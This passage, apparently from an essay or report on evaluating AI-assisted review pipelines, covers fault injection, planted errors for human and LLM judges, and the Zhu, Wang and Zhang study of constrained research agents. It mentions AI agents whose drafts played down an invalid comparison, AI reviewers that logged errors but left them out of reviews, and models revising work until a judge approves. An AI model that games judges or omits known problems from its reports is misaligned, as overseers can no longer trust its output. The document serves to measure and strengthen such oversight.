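Before measuring how often a check works, a firm should make sure it can work at all. Wu found the 67 checks that ran empty code only by breaking a rule on purpose, a kind of test engineers call fault injection. Fault injection is especially useful for error-handling code, because such code may almost never run in normal use.

For each check, the firm can do the following in a separate copy of the system:

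1. Run the check on a good report and confirm that it passes.
2. Introduce the exact fault that the check is there to catch, and confirm that it fails.
3. Follow the alarm to the person or program that should act on it, and confirm that the report does not go out.
4. Remove the fault and confirm that the check passes again.

The third step would catch a warning that disappears on the way. The last step rules out the possibility that a check has started to fail everything.

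One such test may settle whether a fixed rule in ordinary code works under those conditions. An LLM judge can give different verdicts on similar reports, so catching one fault shows only that it sometimes catches them. The firm still needs planted errors to measure how often it does.

The firm should also break the connections between stages. It can make the database time out, return half of a client's transactions, or return last quarter's figures, then see whether the final report mentions a problem. Ideally, someone who did not design the checks would choose the faults, since a harness can miss kinds of fault its designers did not anticipate, as Dip and colleagues' harness did.

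### Noticing an error and stopping it

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as catching an error. Some of the AI reviewers' misses in *ProReviewer* were errors that the system had recorded in its log but left out of the final review. The benchmark rightly counted these as misses, because an author would never have heard about them. But they need a different fix from errors the system never noticed, so it helps to record both whether the system noticed an error and whether it reported it.

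Dong and colleagues' study illustrates how easy it is to confuse the two. Experts first scored 12 videos on their own, using ten criteria. They then saw the AI's score and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The instructions warned that the AI could be wrong but did not mention planted errors.

If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They revised their own scores 21% of the time when the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% of the time when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own scores.

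This is less bad than it sounds. The experts gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, so an expert who spotted a mistake in the AI's score had no reason to change their own. The harm comes when an expert moves towards the planted score and away from the right one. The paper reports this as 17% of revised ratings, which would be about 11 of the 312 ratings with planted errors. But the matching figure for correct AI scores is a share of all ratings. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, the planted errors misled experts about 53 times, and most of the revisions experts made after seeing a planted error were for the worse.

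The 44% therefore measures how often experts noticed wrong scores. To measure how many wrong scores would go uncorrected in a real pipeline, the researchers would have had to make the AI's score final unless an expert overruled it.

### When blocking an output counts as a success

A pipeline can also avoid releasing a wrong output by releasing nothing. This is often right, but evaluators need to report it separately.

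Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out social-science studies from research question to draft paper. In the main experiment, 100 runs used a pipeline without constraints. Another 100 used fixed code for data processing and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for identifying causes, and publication. All the runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three experts judged each run:

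| Share of 100 runs | Unconstrained | Constrained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study not feasible with the data | 63% | 17% |
| Causal method not credible | 69% | 35% |
| Results or text inconsistent | 71% | 22% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

In the constrained column, the share of failures is lower than the share of runs with any one of the defects. This is possible because Zhu and colleagues counted a run as successful containment rather than a failure if the person refused to approve it because of a flaw. In one such run, the agents tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation. The statistical checks showed that the comparison was invalid, early drafts played this down, and the person finally refused to approve the study.

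The 16%, down sharply from 72%, is thus the rate of escaped errors, not the rate at which the constrained agents produced flawed studies. At least 35% of their runs had a defect, and as many as 74% did if no run had more than one. The low end is more plausible because the defects overlapped almost completely in the unconstrained runs. The constrained pipeline therefore stopped between 19 and 58 flawed studies.

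A person who rejected every study would have had a failure rate of zero. The paper does not report how many sound studies the person rejected, so readers cannot rule out a milder version of this. At most 65 of the 100 constrained runs could have produced a sound, approved study, compared with about 28 of the unconstrained runs. The experts were not supposed to know which version they were judging, but a record that ended with a person's refusal would have revealed it.

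A smaller experiment of 80 runs avoids part of this problem by testing the fixed code and the human approvals separately.

| Share counted as failures (20 runs each) | With human approval | Without human approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed code for data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code for data | 45% | 70% |

Nobody could block a study in the right-hand column, so the error rate itself fell from 70% to 35%. This suggests that fixed code prevented errors, although the result is borderline with 20 runs in each group (p ≈ 0.056). The differences between the columns could come from preventing errors, blocking flawed studies, or both.

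The simplest solution is to report four outcomes for each version: sound outputs released, flawed outputs released, flawed outputs blocked, and sound outputs blocked. Readers can then calculate the error rate, detection rate, false alarms and escaped errors, and decide how bad a blocked output is for them.

### Which measurement reveals which problem

| What may be going wrong | Measurement that would reveal it |
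| --- | --- |
| Reviewers check less because another layer has already checked | Plant the same errors for reviewers with and without the earlier layer |
| Reviewers approve more of everything | Report detection and false alarms separately |
| People follow the machine's answer | Measure how often they correct it when it is wrong (q0), and compare with unaided people |
| A checklist or test suite leaves out a kind of fault | Audit a random sample of passes without using the list |
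| Someone ticks an item without doing it | Ask for evidence, and redo a random sample of ticked items |
| A check passes whatever happens | Introduce the fault it should catch |
| An explanation makes wrong answers more convincing | Show the same right and wrong answers with and without it |
| A scaffold removes only the visible errors | Find the full error rate from independent ground truth, by kind of error |
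| Judges share blind spots | Count the planted errors that all of them miss |
| A model revises its work until the judge approves | Audit the final versions, including drafts that were right at the start |
| Warnings disappear between stages | Make a tool fail, and trace the failure to the final output |
| Agents leave problems to each other | Plant errors that appear only when someone compares the parts, and record who noticed and who acted |
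| A pipeline looks safe because it releases little | Count sound and flawed outputs separately, both released and blocked |
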